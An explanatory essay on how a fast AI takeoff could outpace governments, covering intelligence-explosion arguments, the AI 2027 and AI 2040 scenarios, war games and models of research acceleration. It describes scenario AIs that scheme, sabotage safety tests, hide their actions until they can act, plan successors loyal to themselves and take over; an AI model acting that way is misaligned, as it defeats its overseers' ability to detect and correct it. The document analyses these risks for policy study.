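# How a Fast AI Takeoff Could Outpace Governments, and Whether It Could End in Oligarchy or Extinction

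## What a fast AI takeoff is and why speed matters to governments

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches humans to superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. A takeoff is fast if it takes months or a few years rather than decades. No one has observed a takeoff. Speed matters to governments because laws, treaties and new agencies often take years to put in place, and a fast takeoff could begin and end within one term of office.

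The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is that AI research is intellectual work, which AI systems may be able to do. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them. AI research automation extends that practice to the rest of the job: choosing questions, designing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. If AI systems do this well, each generation helps build a successor that does the research even better. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. An intelligence explosion is the strong version, in which the loop compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

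Better software alone might drive such an explosion. New chips need factories that take years to build, whereas a company can use a better algorithm almost at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such developers now employ.

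What all this labour would do depends on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Developers train a system on examples and graded tasks rather than programming its goals directly, and they have no reliable way to check which goals the training produced. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the systems they built.

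### Good's argument and the dispute over suddenness

The argument for a fast takeoff predates any AI that could test it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a proviso that Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

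Good thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he had already considered who should control it. Three years before his famous paper, Good (1962) wanted there to be, sooner or later, only one of these "futuristic oracles", under United Nations control, because he feared several would come into conflict.

Good's argument that a better designer can make a still better one doesn't establish how fast this would happen. The gain at each step might shrink, or each step might take a decade. For this reason, Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, to include loops that only raise the pace of progress by some multiple and loops whose gains soon fizzle out.

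In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began a long argument about how fast an AI takeoff would be. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects that argument and a later live debate. Hanson held that innovation consists mostly of small gains spread over a whole economy, so no single project can outrun everyone else. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team set out in the 1960s to build tools for building better tools. The team produced the mouse and an early form of hypertext, then lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson asked why improving itself would let an AI pull far ahead of everyone else when the same approach had not done so for Engelbart's team.

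Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. If a researcher makes a tool 50% better, and the tool accounts for 5% of the researcher's own performance, the researcher gains only 2.5%, which is probably too little to find the next improvement. If the tool accounts for half, the gain is 25%. Engelbart could speed up the typing but could not change the brain that did the thinking, whereas an AI could work on its equivalent of the brain. Hanson thought this argument left out most of what growth economists know, since economies are full of mutually reinforcing loops that do not accelerate. He still thought there was a small chance that Yudkowsky was right, and that this possibility was worth guarding against.

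Neither picture fits 2026 very well. Hanson described Yudkowsky's scenario as a "brain in a box in a basement", but the leading companies are deploying more capital, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, according to Chan and colleagues. They also train their systems heavily on human writing, much as Hanson said machines would have to inherit what is in people's heads. But they are trying to close the loop Yudkowsky described, in which the researchers themselves would run on computers.

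The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano shifted the dispute with a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds", which accepted that AI would transform the world but argued that the run-up would be conspicuous, because "AI which is merely very powerful" would come before incredibly powerful AI. Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* checked the historical record for this pattern and found only two growth spurts without such a run-up. Both appear in sparse data from before 3000 BC, and the older one coincided with the start of farming.

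In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replied that smooth technological progress can have abrupt consequences. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does has reason to wait, but a few more hours of development could let it hide everything and give it reason to act. Yudkowsky also doubted that obvious signs of an approaching takeoff would prompt governments to respond. During Covid, he argued, everyone was alarmed, but the US drug regulator still moved at its "leisurely pace".

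AI Impacts records that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined a fast takeoff as one that takes minutes to days, and called a takeoff of months or years "moderate". Most of what forecasters now call fast would have been moderate by those definitions. Even a "gradual" takeoff can be quick. Tom Davidson, a researcher who modelled a supposedly slow takeoff, got about three years from AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Astral Codex Ten's review, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but too steep to ski safely.

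Christiano's own position shows how far the old camps have converged. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. On that schedule, superintelligence would arrive before the economic warning that the 2018 essay led readers to expect, a four-year doubling of the world economy. Such a doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy grows at roughly 3%.

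Researchers still disagree about how likely a fast takeoff is, but less than they used to. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. He sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance at around 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Both think the situation already calls for a serious plan.

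### The argument as separate claims

The step from a technical loop to a political disaster takes several claims, and they are easier to judge apart:

- (1) AI systems come to do most or all AI research.
- (2) AI progress then accelerates sharply.
- (3) Governments act too late to change the result.
- (4a) If the AI obeys a few people, the result may be oligarchy, in the sense of lasting rule by a small group that controls the most capable AI, with no working check on it.
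- (4b) If the AI obeys no one, the result may be human extinction.

Any of these claims can fail even if the ones before it hold. Automation may stop before it is complete. Chan and colleagues, who take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years, note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people finish in hours or days. If some of these tasks continue to need humans, research will speed up, but how fast humans work will still limit its pace.

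Full automation of AI research might also speed up progress less than expected. Good ideas get harder to find, experiments need scarce chips no matter how many researchers there are, and a large training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on the shortage of chips for experiments mixed. Whether the AI workforce grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of research is an empirical question, which economists summarize in one number, the returns to research effort.

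The argument that a takeoff could outpace governments assumes that technology would speed up but people would not. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that with only 24 hours to decide, the government would have taken a course "quite different and filled with far more risks". The exercise assumes the tenfold speed-up, so it supports the claim that haste leads to bad decisions, but it isn't evidence that AI would cause such a speed-up.

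Governments could still respond in time. AI may become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman at everything, which would give governments some warning. Supply chains and physical experiments could slow its effects, and officials could use AI themselves. A government that had already prepared emergency powers would not need to legislate during the crisis.

A fast takeoff could end in oligarchy only if alignment succeeds, at least in the narrow sense that AIs obey instructions, while extinction would require alignment to fail. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo described a world in which a handful of companies each run a million copies of their smartest AIs, so that about ten "minds" decide almost everything. If developers have learned to set the values of those systems, whoever gives the instructions holds enormous power, but if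 they have not, nobody holds that power.

Even then, neither ending is inevitable. Rival companies and states may stay close enough behind to check the leader, although Ord observes that faster progress turns a lead of a few months into a wider gap in capability. Misaligned AI might be containable, or might leave people alive but with little influence. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, describes extinction as the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. Kokotajlo and Erdil, by contrast, discussed how much comfort to take from present AIs mostly behaving well.

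Separating these steps matters because their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives a 70% chance to automation, 70% to sharp acceleration if automation happens, and 70% to governments responding too late if both happen is giving about a 34% chance to all three, before considering whether oligarchy or extinction follows. The steps are not independent, since sharper acceleration makes it more likely that governments will respond too late.

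The evidence differs for each link in the chain. Company records and controlled trials can show how much AI already speeds up AI research, and mathematical models can show under what conditions that would lead to acceleration. War games and the record of legislation offer evidence about how governments react, though no government has yet faced a fast takeoff. No one has observed AI lead to oligarchy or extinction, so the case for each rests on argument, historical analogy and experiments with present-day models. Forecasts and surveys cover the whole chain, and readers usually can't tell from a single figure for "catastrophe" which link the forecaster doubts.

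A slow takeoff could also end badly. Kokotajlo has sketched one in which modest AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any restraint. And a fast takeoff could go well. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view that alignment alone determines the outcome, and they list much longer healthy lives and great material abundance among the possible gains.

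### Four dates, and which one is the deadline

"When will it happen?" has several answers, because "it" refers to different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six, of which four matter most for policy:

- The arrival of a capability. The AI Futures Project uses two markers: the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human ones working without AI, and the top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Either might exist first in internal deployment, that is, in use inside one company, unknown to the public or the state.
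- Effects on the world, such as a jump in economic growth, mass unemployment or a shift in military power.
- The point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.
- Visible catastrophe: AIs or a small clique openly in charge, or people dying in large numbers.

These can be years apart and need not come in this order. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, gives the example of a superhuman AI still confined to its developer's computers. Nobody knows how to align it, other groups will soon build and release their own, and there is no time left to persuade them of the danger. The takeover itself might still be years away, but nobody can prevent it any more.

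Economic statistics would be a poor warning sign in such a case. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that accelerating the world economy requires designing, testing and mass-producing new goods, while gaining political influence may take only one very capable and very expensive AI. European empires are the historical parallel. European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas by 1700, but world growth did not really pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying on this analogy, and accepts that the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates. This uncertainty is a reason for governments not to wait for growth figures before acting.

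A government's deadline is therefore the point of no return, because it can still act after a capability arrives but may not be able to by the time a catastrophe is visible. In his most recent estimates, Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that his estimate for a takeover itself is much lower. Much of what a government could hope to influence is whether such AI, once it exists, leads to a takeover.

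No one can predict exactly when this deadline will fall. Control may erode over several years, and officials might recognise only afterwards, if at all, that the deadline has passed. Officials would also have to start well before it, since Chan and colleagues expect legal and institutional safeguards to take years to establish. They recommend preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence comes in, but warn that a government with the power to slow AI research could use it against every company except a favoured one.

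## Written scenarios and war games

A written scenario sets out what AI can do in a given month and what officials know and do about it. The best known is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). Millions of people have read it, including US Vice President Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) write-up of an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo.

### AI 2027, month by month

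AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain's models, Agent-1 to Agent-4, do more and more of its research, and a "progress multiplier" measures the effect. At 4x, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one month as its staff would make in four months without AI. The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from extra computing power, which arrives no faster than before.

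| Period | What the AI can do | What governments know and do |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 to early 2026 | Agent-1 helps with coding and raises the pace of algorithmic progress to 1.5x. | OpenBrain assures the US government that Agent-1 will refuse malicious requests. |
| Mid-2026 | DeepCent's models trail OpenBrain's by about six months. | China's leader begins to nationalise AI research and pool chips at one guarded site. Chinese intelligence plans to steal a model. |
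| Late 2026 | A cheaper Agent-1 upends the job market for junior programmers. | The Pentagon quietly buys more from OpenBrain, but procurement rules slow it down. In Washington, 10,000 people protest against AI. |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 reaches 3x. If it escaped, it might be able to survive and copy itself. | About 50 US officials know what Agent-2 can do. So do Chinese spies. |
| February | Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human hackers and can run as thousands of copies. | OpenBrain briefs the National Security Council. The President decides against nationalising the company for now. China steals Agent-2, and US cyberattacks in reply do little damage. |
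| March to April | Agent-3 beats the best human coders and reaches 4x. Its developers can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. | Governments take no new steps. |
| May | OpenBrain keeps Agent-3 for its own use. | The President and his advisers agree that human-level AI is probably imminent, and tighten security. |
| June | Agent-3 reaches 10x. Most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute usefully. | Governments take no new steps. |
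| July | OpenBrain releases a cheaper Agent-3 to the public. | Rival companies ask for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but it already has the President's support. |
| August | OpenBrain reaches 25x. | The White House wiretaps OpenBrain's staff, tightens chip exports and asks for plans to attack Chinese data centres. China proposes arms control and gets nowhere. |
| September | Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, reaches about 50x. It is secretly working against OpenBrain. | The evidence stays inside the company. |
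| October | Agent-4 runs much of OpenBrain's daily business, including its cybersecurity. | A leak reaches the press. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House creates the committee that votes. |

The US government first acts too late in February. The President has just added security requirements to OpenBrain's Pentagon contract when Chinese agents use an insider's login to steal a copy of Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the model. They take the weights in small pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours.

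In May the President's advisers agree that human-level AI is close but disagree about what that implies, so they concentrate on security. Anyone who works on OpenBrain's models must get a security clearance within two months. Some employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs or influence because others fear they will leak information. Britain's AI Safety Institute learns nothing, because OpenBrain's promise to share models with it before deployment didn't cover internal deployment.

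By September, OpenBrain is making a year of algorithmic progress every week, and the humans there can barely follow it. Agent-4 is misaligned and plans to build a successor that will be loyal to it. Agent-3, which tests Agent-4, finds that Agent-4 gets better at some safety tasks when its workings are slightly scrambled, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage them. Tools that read the model's internal activity also raise alarms, but they have given false positives before. The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3. Company leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind.

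In October a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The White House then amends its existing contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, which has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and humanity goes extinct. In the other it votes 6–4 to slow down, and a small group ends up with power over everyone's future. Two members switching sides would change the result. The summary of *AI 2027* adds that the people making this decision would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

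### How much warning officials get

How much warning the government has before the vote depends on who has to know and how much they have to understand. In January, nine months before the vote, about 50 officials know what Agent-2 can do. The National Security Council is briefed in February, eight months before. In May, five months before, the President's circle agrees that human-level AI is near, and in August, two months before, the White House grasps that an intelligence explosion is under way. Congress learns about Agent-4 from a newspaper in the month of the vote.

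If each multiplier in the table holds until the next one, OpenBrain makes about 110 months of algorithmic progress at the old human pace, or roughly nine years, in the eight months from February to September. More than six of those years come in August and September alone. If an official takes two months to study the problem, OpenBrain will have replaced the model in question by the time the official finishes.

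Nearly everything officials do during this time is about China. They harden OpenBrain's security, hack DeepCent, screen staff and restrict chip exports. A much smaller group doesn't start planning for an AI that escapes human control until August, and it settles on little more than an emergency shutdown system for data centres. So the officials in *AI 2027* are late mainly because they prepare for the wrong problem, and the few people who see the risk of losing control work inside a secretive company.

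In *AI 2027*, Congress and the courts do nothing that matters before October. *AI 2027* assumes, in a note, that both are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. A reader who rejects that assumption would expect a different story.

The pace is also an important assumption. During 2027 the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. AI 2027 says this could plausibly happen up to five times more slowly or more quickly. At the slowest pace, the eight months after the February briefing would become 40, enough time for a presidential election and new legislation. At the fastest, they would shrink to seven weeks.

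### How the authors wrote it

AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing to an ending. That draft was then thrown away and the process repeated. According to AI 2027, no particular ending was planned. The first ending was the one in which OpenBrain races ahead. The slowdown ending was written afterwards to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, and it was harder to write because it had to get from a bad situation to a good result. The work also involved about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis in assigned roles, and comments from more than 100 people.

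AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores up to the end of 2026. It describes that part as much better grounded than what follows, because in 2027 AI starts to accelerate its own development and past trends are no longer a guide. It calls predicting superhuman AI an "impossible task" and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go.

The stated aim of AI 2027 is accuracy, and it explicitly does not recommend either ending. Its authors never claimed that human-level AI was more likely than not to arrive in 2027. That year was their mode, the single most likely year, while their medians, the dates by which they thought it had an even chance of arriving, ranged from 2028 to 2035. The mode can come well before the median when a forecaster thinks progress will probably be fast but might take decades. They have since revised their dates.

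Kokotajlo had written a less careful scenario in August 2021. It got many things wrong, but it anticipated chip export controls, $100 million training runs and models that reason step by step in writing, all more than a year before ChatGPT. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026) credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the prediction was specific and public. These successes are evidence that the authors are good at forecasting AI, but much weaker evidence that they can forecast how a president or a Communist Party leadership would react to it, which the second half of the story depends on.

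### AI 2040: a scenario in which governments act in time

In July 2026 the same group published *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), this time describing what they think governments should do, which they call Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a verified agreement that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

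The plan gives governments a demanding calendar:

- **Before 2029:** Engineers develop equipment that lets each country check what the other's data centres are doing. Alexander puts the work at one to two years, so it would have to start by 2027 or 2028.
- **2029:** The United States and China make the deal. According to *Executive summary*, a reader's outline of the plan, each country declares its computing power and all new training runs stop while negotiations continue. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that the other side can audit.
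- **Early 2030s:** Training resumes under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. Companies publish how they train their models.
- **Mid-2030s:** Development pauses at top-expert-dominating AI. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment under close guard.
- **Around 2040:** Governments let superintelligence go ahead, if they are confident that alignment is solved. If it isn't, the pause can continue.

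Estimates suggest that most of the verification is technically feasible. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in data centres too large to hide, and that monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. Alexander puts the share of chips that inspectors could find at 98.5%. The group calculates that a country that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion with them.

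That is one reason the plan can't go much slower. Another is that arms control agreements don't last. Alexander points out that the START treaties limited US and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before the two countries fell out over Ukraine, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. If Plan A collapsed after several years, the United States and China would have far more chips than when they signed, and the race would restart at a higher speed. Plan A therefore proposes that each side be able to destroy the computing power the other has added since the deal. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo suggests remote kill switches, or building the new data centres in third countries. The United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centres without attacking its homeland.

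Plan A estimates how early a competent government would have to start acting. If its dates are right, a president who takes office in January 2029 and only then orders the monitoring equipment will have it in 2030 or 2031, when superintelligence may already exist. Plan A can't show whether governments would act in time, because its authors decided in advance that the American government would. Alexander says that in the story America "makes only good choices", while every other country behaves as the authors would really expect.

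The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo estimates that even then the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15%. Together, these figures imply a 4% to 17% chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid total catastrophe. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends so much on American progress that slowing American progress would also slow China's.

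Even this slow path would be very hard to govern, because officials would have to enforce the deal while the economy doubled about once a year and the share of Americans with paid work fell to 8% by the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo also expects old political factions to collapse during this period and new ones to form around issues that nobody argues about today.

Critics also attack the plan's politics. In a comment under the launch post, reader Csaba Tóth objects that the plan assumes political leaders will see AI and competition with China as a single problem by 2028, when most politicians treat them as two. He also asks why a government that had concluded AI companies were too powerful wouldn't take them over. The legal tools exist, the companies are unpopular, and a takeover is easier to explain to voters than a verification treaty. His question is fair because, according to SmarterX's *The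 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*, the 2028 election in the story centers on rival plans for AI.

*What Plan A Cannot Verify* makes a different objection. In most of the possible failures described in Plan A's appendix, the monitoring works but people make bad decisions. Regulators defer to the companies they oversee, officials approve systems whose risks they underestimate, or a leader decides to break out and dares the world to respond. Similarly, in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team catches Agent-4 in September, but the decision still depends on whether ten people want to believe the evidence. Better detection would warn governments earlier, but it wouldn't by itself make them act.

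Disaster might also have no single turning point. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes such a future in his 2025 essay "Catastrophe through Chaos". Powerful AI arrives while companies and states are under great strain and institutions are unprepared. One of many possible failures happens, and it is hard to say afterwards what went wrong. A government watching for a decision like the one in *AI 2027* might never see one.

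### What players in government roles do

In a war game, people choose what officials do, so the author does not have to guess. The AI Futures Project's game gives players roles such as the US government, China, the leading companies and the AI safety community. One player acts as the AI and draws its goals from a set that includes aligned, misaligned and mixed goals.

One participant's experience of two sessions shows how much the outcome can depend on a single government. In the first, the US government was far more cautious and competent than the players expected it to be in reality. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China had those qualities and everyone else behaved normally. The AIs won easily because China had much less leverage over the leading AI companies. Two sessions are weak evidence, but they fit Plan A's assumption that the American president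 matters most.

Intelligence Rising is an older game about the AI race between the United States, China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. From 43 games over four years, its facilitators concluded that races were destabilising and that players often reached international agreements which then came under strain. Despite the number of games, the evidence is mostly the facilitators' memories and interpretations.

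The US think tank RAND runs a more formal series called "Infinite Potential". Each exercise simulates the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion. Players work out what an AI crisis means for the country, debate options their staffs have prepared, and recommend a response. Girven, who works on the series, sees it as a way to test whether society can keep control when events move faster than ever before.

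In the "Two Moonshots" scenario in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players' advice depended on how much time they thought was left. Acting fast also meant cutting short the government's normal process. This is a problem for any plan that relies on officials reacting well at the last minute, because the less time they believe they have, the more willing they are to skip the consultation and review that would catch a mistake or restrain an ambitious colleague.

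Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that players in the four runs of "Robot Insurgency" repeatedly stressed the capabilities and plans the government needs to have before a crisis starts. RAND's largest set of games of this kind covered a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, ran the pandemic game ten times with 119 participants, including senior government officials.

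None of these exercises can show how late a government would notice the danger. RAND calls them "Day After" exercises because the players already know about the crisis when they begin. In *AI 2027*, most of the delay comes before that point, while the evidence is secret or ambiguous, or other emergencies take priority. AI rises to second place on the President's list of priorities in February, behind whatever crisis is happening at the time.

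RAND's European exercises come closer to this earlier stage. Senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France had to respond to a wave of cyberattacks that criminals carried out with a fictional AI model called FlowGPT. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that one of the main disputes was about when the attacks stopped being a routine problem and became a national crisis. The officials also had a reason to wait, because their own government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, and acting against the company meant admitting a mistake.

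In the second half of the exercise, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safety limits and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. Officials could have put pressure on FlowGPT's developer in the first half, but now they had no company to pressure. A government that takes too long to decide whether it faces a crisis can lose options like this one.

In May 2026 the US Army ran a cyber war game with technology executives, set in 2027. Afterwards, Breaking Defense (2026) reports, officials were considering giving AI agents more autonomy in wartime, with the amount of human involvement depending on the danger. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, suggested that in a conflict "perhaps there's a different risk appetite than in normal peacetime". Delegating decisions to AI would let a government keep pace with a fast attack, but the government would then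 be relying on systems it has less time to check, which is what causes OpenBrain's problems with Agent-4.

### Detail, probability and pretend officials

Adding detail to a scenario can make it more believable, even though it also makes the scenario less likely to happen. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a break would follow. The invasion made the break easier to imagine, so the second group gave a higher probability, even though an invasion was only one of the ways a break could come about.

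*AI 2027* contains dozens of such details, and a story with just ten turning points, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, has only an 11% chance of coming true. The chance that the scenario would happen exactly as written was always close to zero, as its authors would agree.

The main warning of AI 2027 is not necessarily improbable, because it doesn't depend on every event in the scenario. The theft of Agent-2 could fail, or the whistleblower could stay silent, and officials would still have only months to respond. Without the whistleblower they would have less reason to respond, and AI 2027 describes it as very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4's scheming. The warning depends much more on assumptions about the speed of research and the size of the leading company's lead. If automated research produced a 3x speed-up and then stalled, or if the leading company were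 two years ahead and could wait without losing its lead, governments would have much more time.

War games have the opposite weakness, because real people make the choices but the circumstances are artificial. A player who shuts down a data centre loses no campaign donations and faces no angry shareholders. Players also know from the start that the game is about a dangerous AI, whereas a real official has to work out which of many alarming memos deserves attention. Both differences probably make players act sooner than officials would. On the other hand, real officials would have more than an afternoon to decide, along with intelligence agencies and large staffs, and real fear might help them focus. RAND reduces the problem by recruiting current and former officials, but it can't reproduce the pressure they would face in a real crisis.

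The games also provide less independent support for *AI 2027* than their number suggests. *AI 2027* drew on the results of its own exercises, which were designed around the same view of how AI would develop. If players kept running out of time, that was partly because the rules made AI advance quickly. A better test would use the same players and vary the speed of AI progress to find how slow it must be for a government team to succeed.

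The AI Futures Project answers the complaint about detail by arguing that abstract claims about the future are easy to defend because they are vague, whereas a dated story exposes its weak steps and lets everyone check later who was right. It offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. *AI 2040* extends the argument to policy, with the claim that most proposals sound reasonable until someone tries to write a plausible story in which they work. The group calls this test "scenario scrutiny" and notes that armed forces, intelligence agencies and pandemic planners do something similar.

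This is a good defence of writing scenarios, but it doesn't justify treating any one of them as a forecast of how governments will behave. A single vivid story can also make readers overlook other possibilities, even when its authors warn against that. CFG, a European think tank, instead publishes a set of AI scenarios, each with several possible endings, and looks for the decisions policymakers would have to make in them. A decision that comes up in many scenarios is worth preparing for even if nobody knows which future is coming.

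## Mathematical models of accelerating AI progress

How much time officials have in a scenario like *AI 2027* depends on how sharply AI research speeds up once AI does it. Most attempts to work this out start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how an economy produces new ideas. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI software:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. Below 1, it less than doubles progress, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly good ideas run out. If β is above zero, the percentage rate at which a fixed staff improves the software falls as the software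 gets better.

While humans do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, E grows with A. Suppose a company finds a way to run its AI researchers on half the computing power. The same chips can now run twice as many of them, so doubling A has doubled E. In symbols, E = kA, where k is a constant. Some improvements make each AI researcher better instead of cheaper. Chan and colleagues treat these the same way, as if doubling A still doubled the workforce, although they call that assumption potentially questionable. Putting kA in place of E and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

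(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so progress accelerates, while if r is below 1, progress slows down. The stock of chips stays the same, so this is a model of a software-driven intelligence explosion.

### Nine doublings in 17 months

In their worked example, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The exponents differ by 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly how long better software now takes to double the efficiency of AI training. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine.

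The table lists those nine doublings beside the same calculation with r at 0.7 and β unchanged.

| Doubling | Months it takes (r = 1.39) | Months elapsed | Months it takes (r = 0.7) | Months elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 16.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 8.4 | 25.4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.0 | 10.4 | 35.8 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 15.1 | 12.9 | 48.6 |
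| 7 | 0.9 | 16.0 | 15.9 | 64.5 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 16.7 | 19.6 | 84.1 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 17.2 | 24.1 | 108.2 |

With r at 1.39, a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks by the end of the 17 months. Most of the change comes late. Only about a quarter of the doublings happen in the first eight and a half months, when the software becomes about five times better and the pace of progress not quite doubles. In the second half, the software becomes another hundred times better. An official who looked at the figures halfway through would see rapid but fairly familiar progress.

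If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before. The same nine doublings take nine years, and by the end software is improving at less than a sixth of its original pace.

An r above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff either. If r is 1.07 and β stays the same, progress takes about seven years to become ten times faster. By then the software would have to be more than 100 trillion times better, which may well be impossible.

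The two exponents also matter separately. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, but economists usually assume λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and β is lowered to keep r at 1.39, the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months instead of 17.

### How well anyone knows r

The values in the example are averages of estimates for three fields of AI research by Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They used the number of published papers in each field as a stand-in for research labour and compared its growth with improvements in software efficiency. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90% credible interval, the range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value, is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning extend lower, one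 from 0.73 to 2.09 and the other from 0.38 to 2.71, so both allow for either an explosion or progress that slows down.

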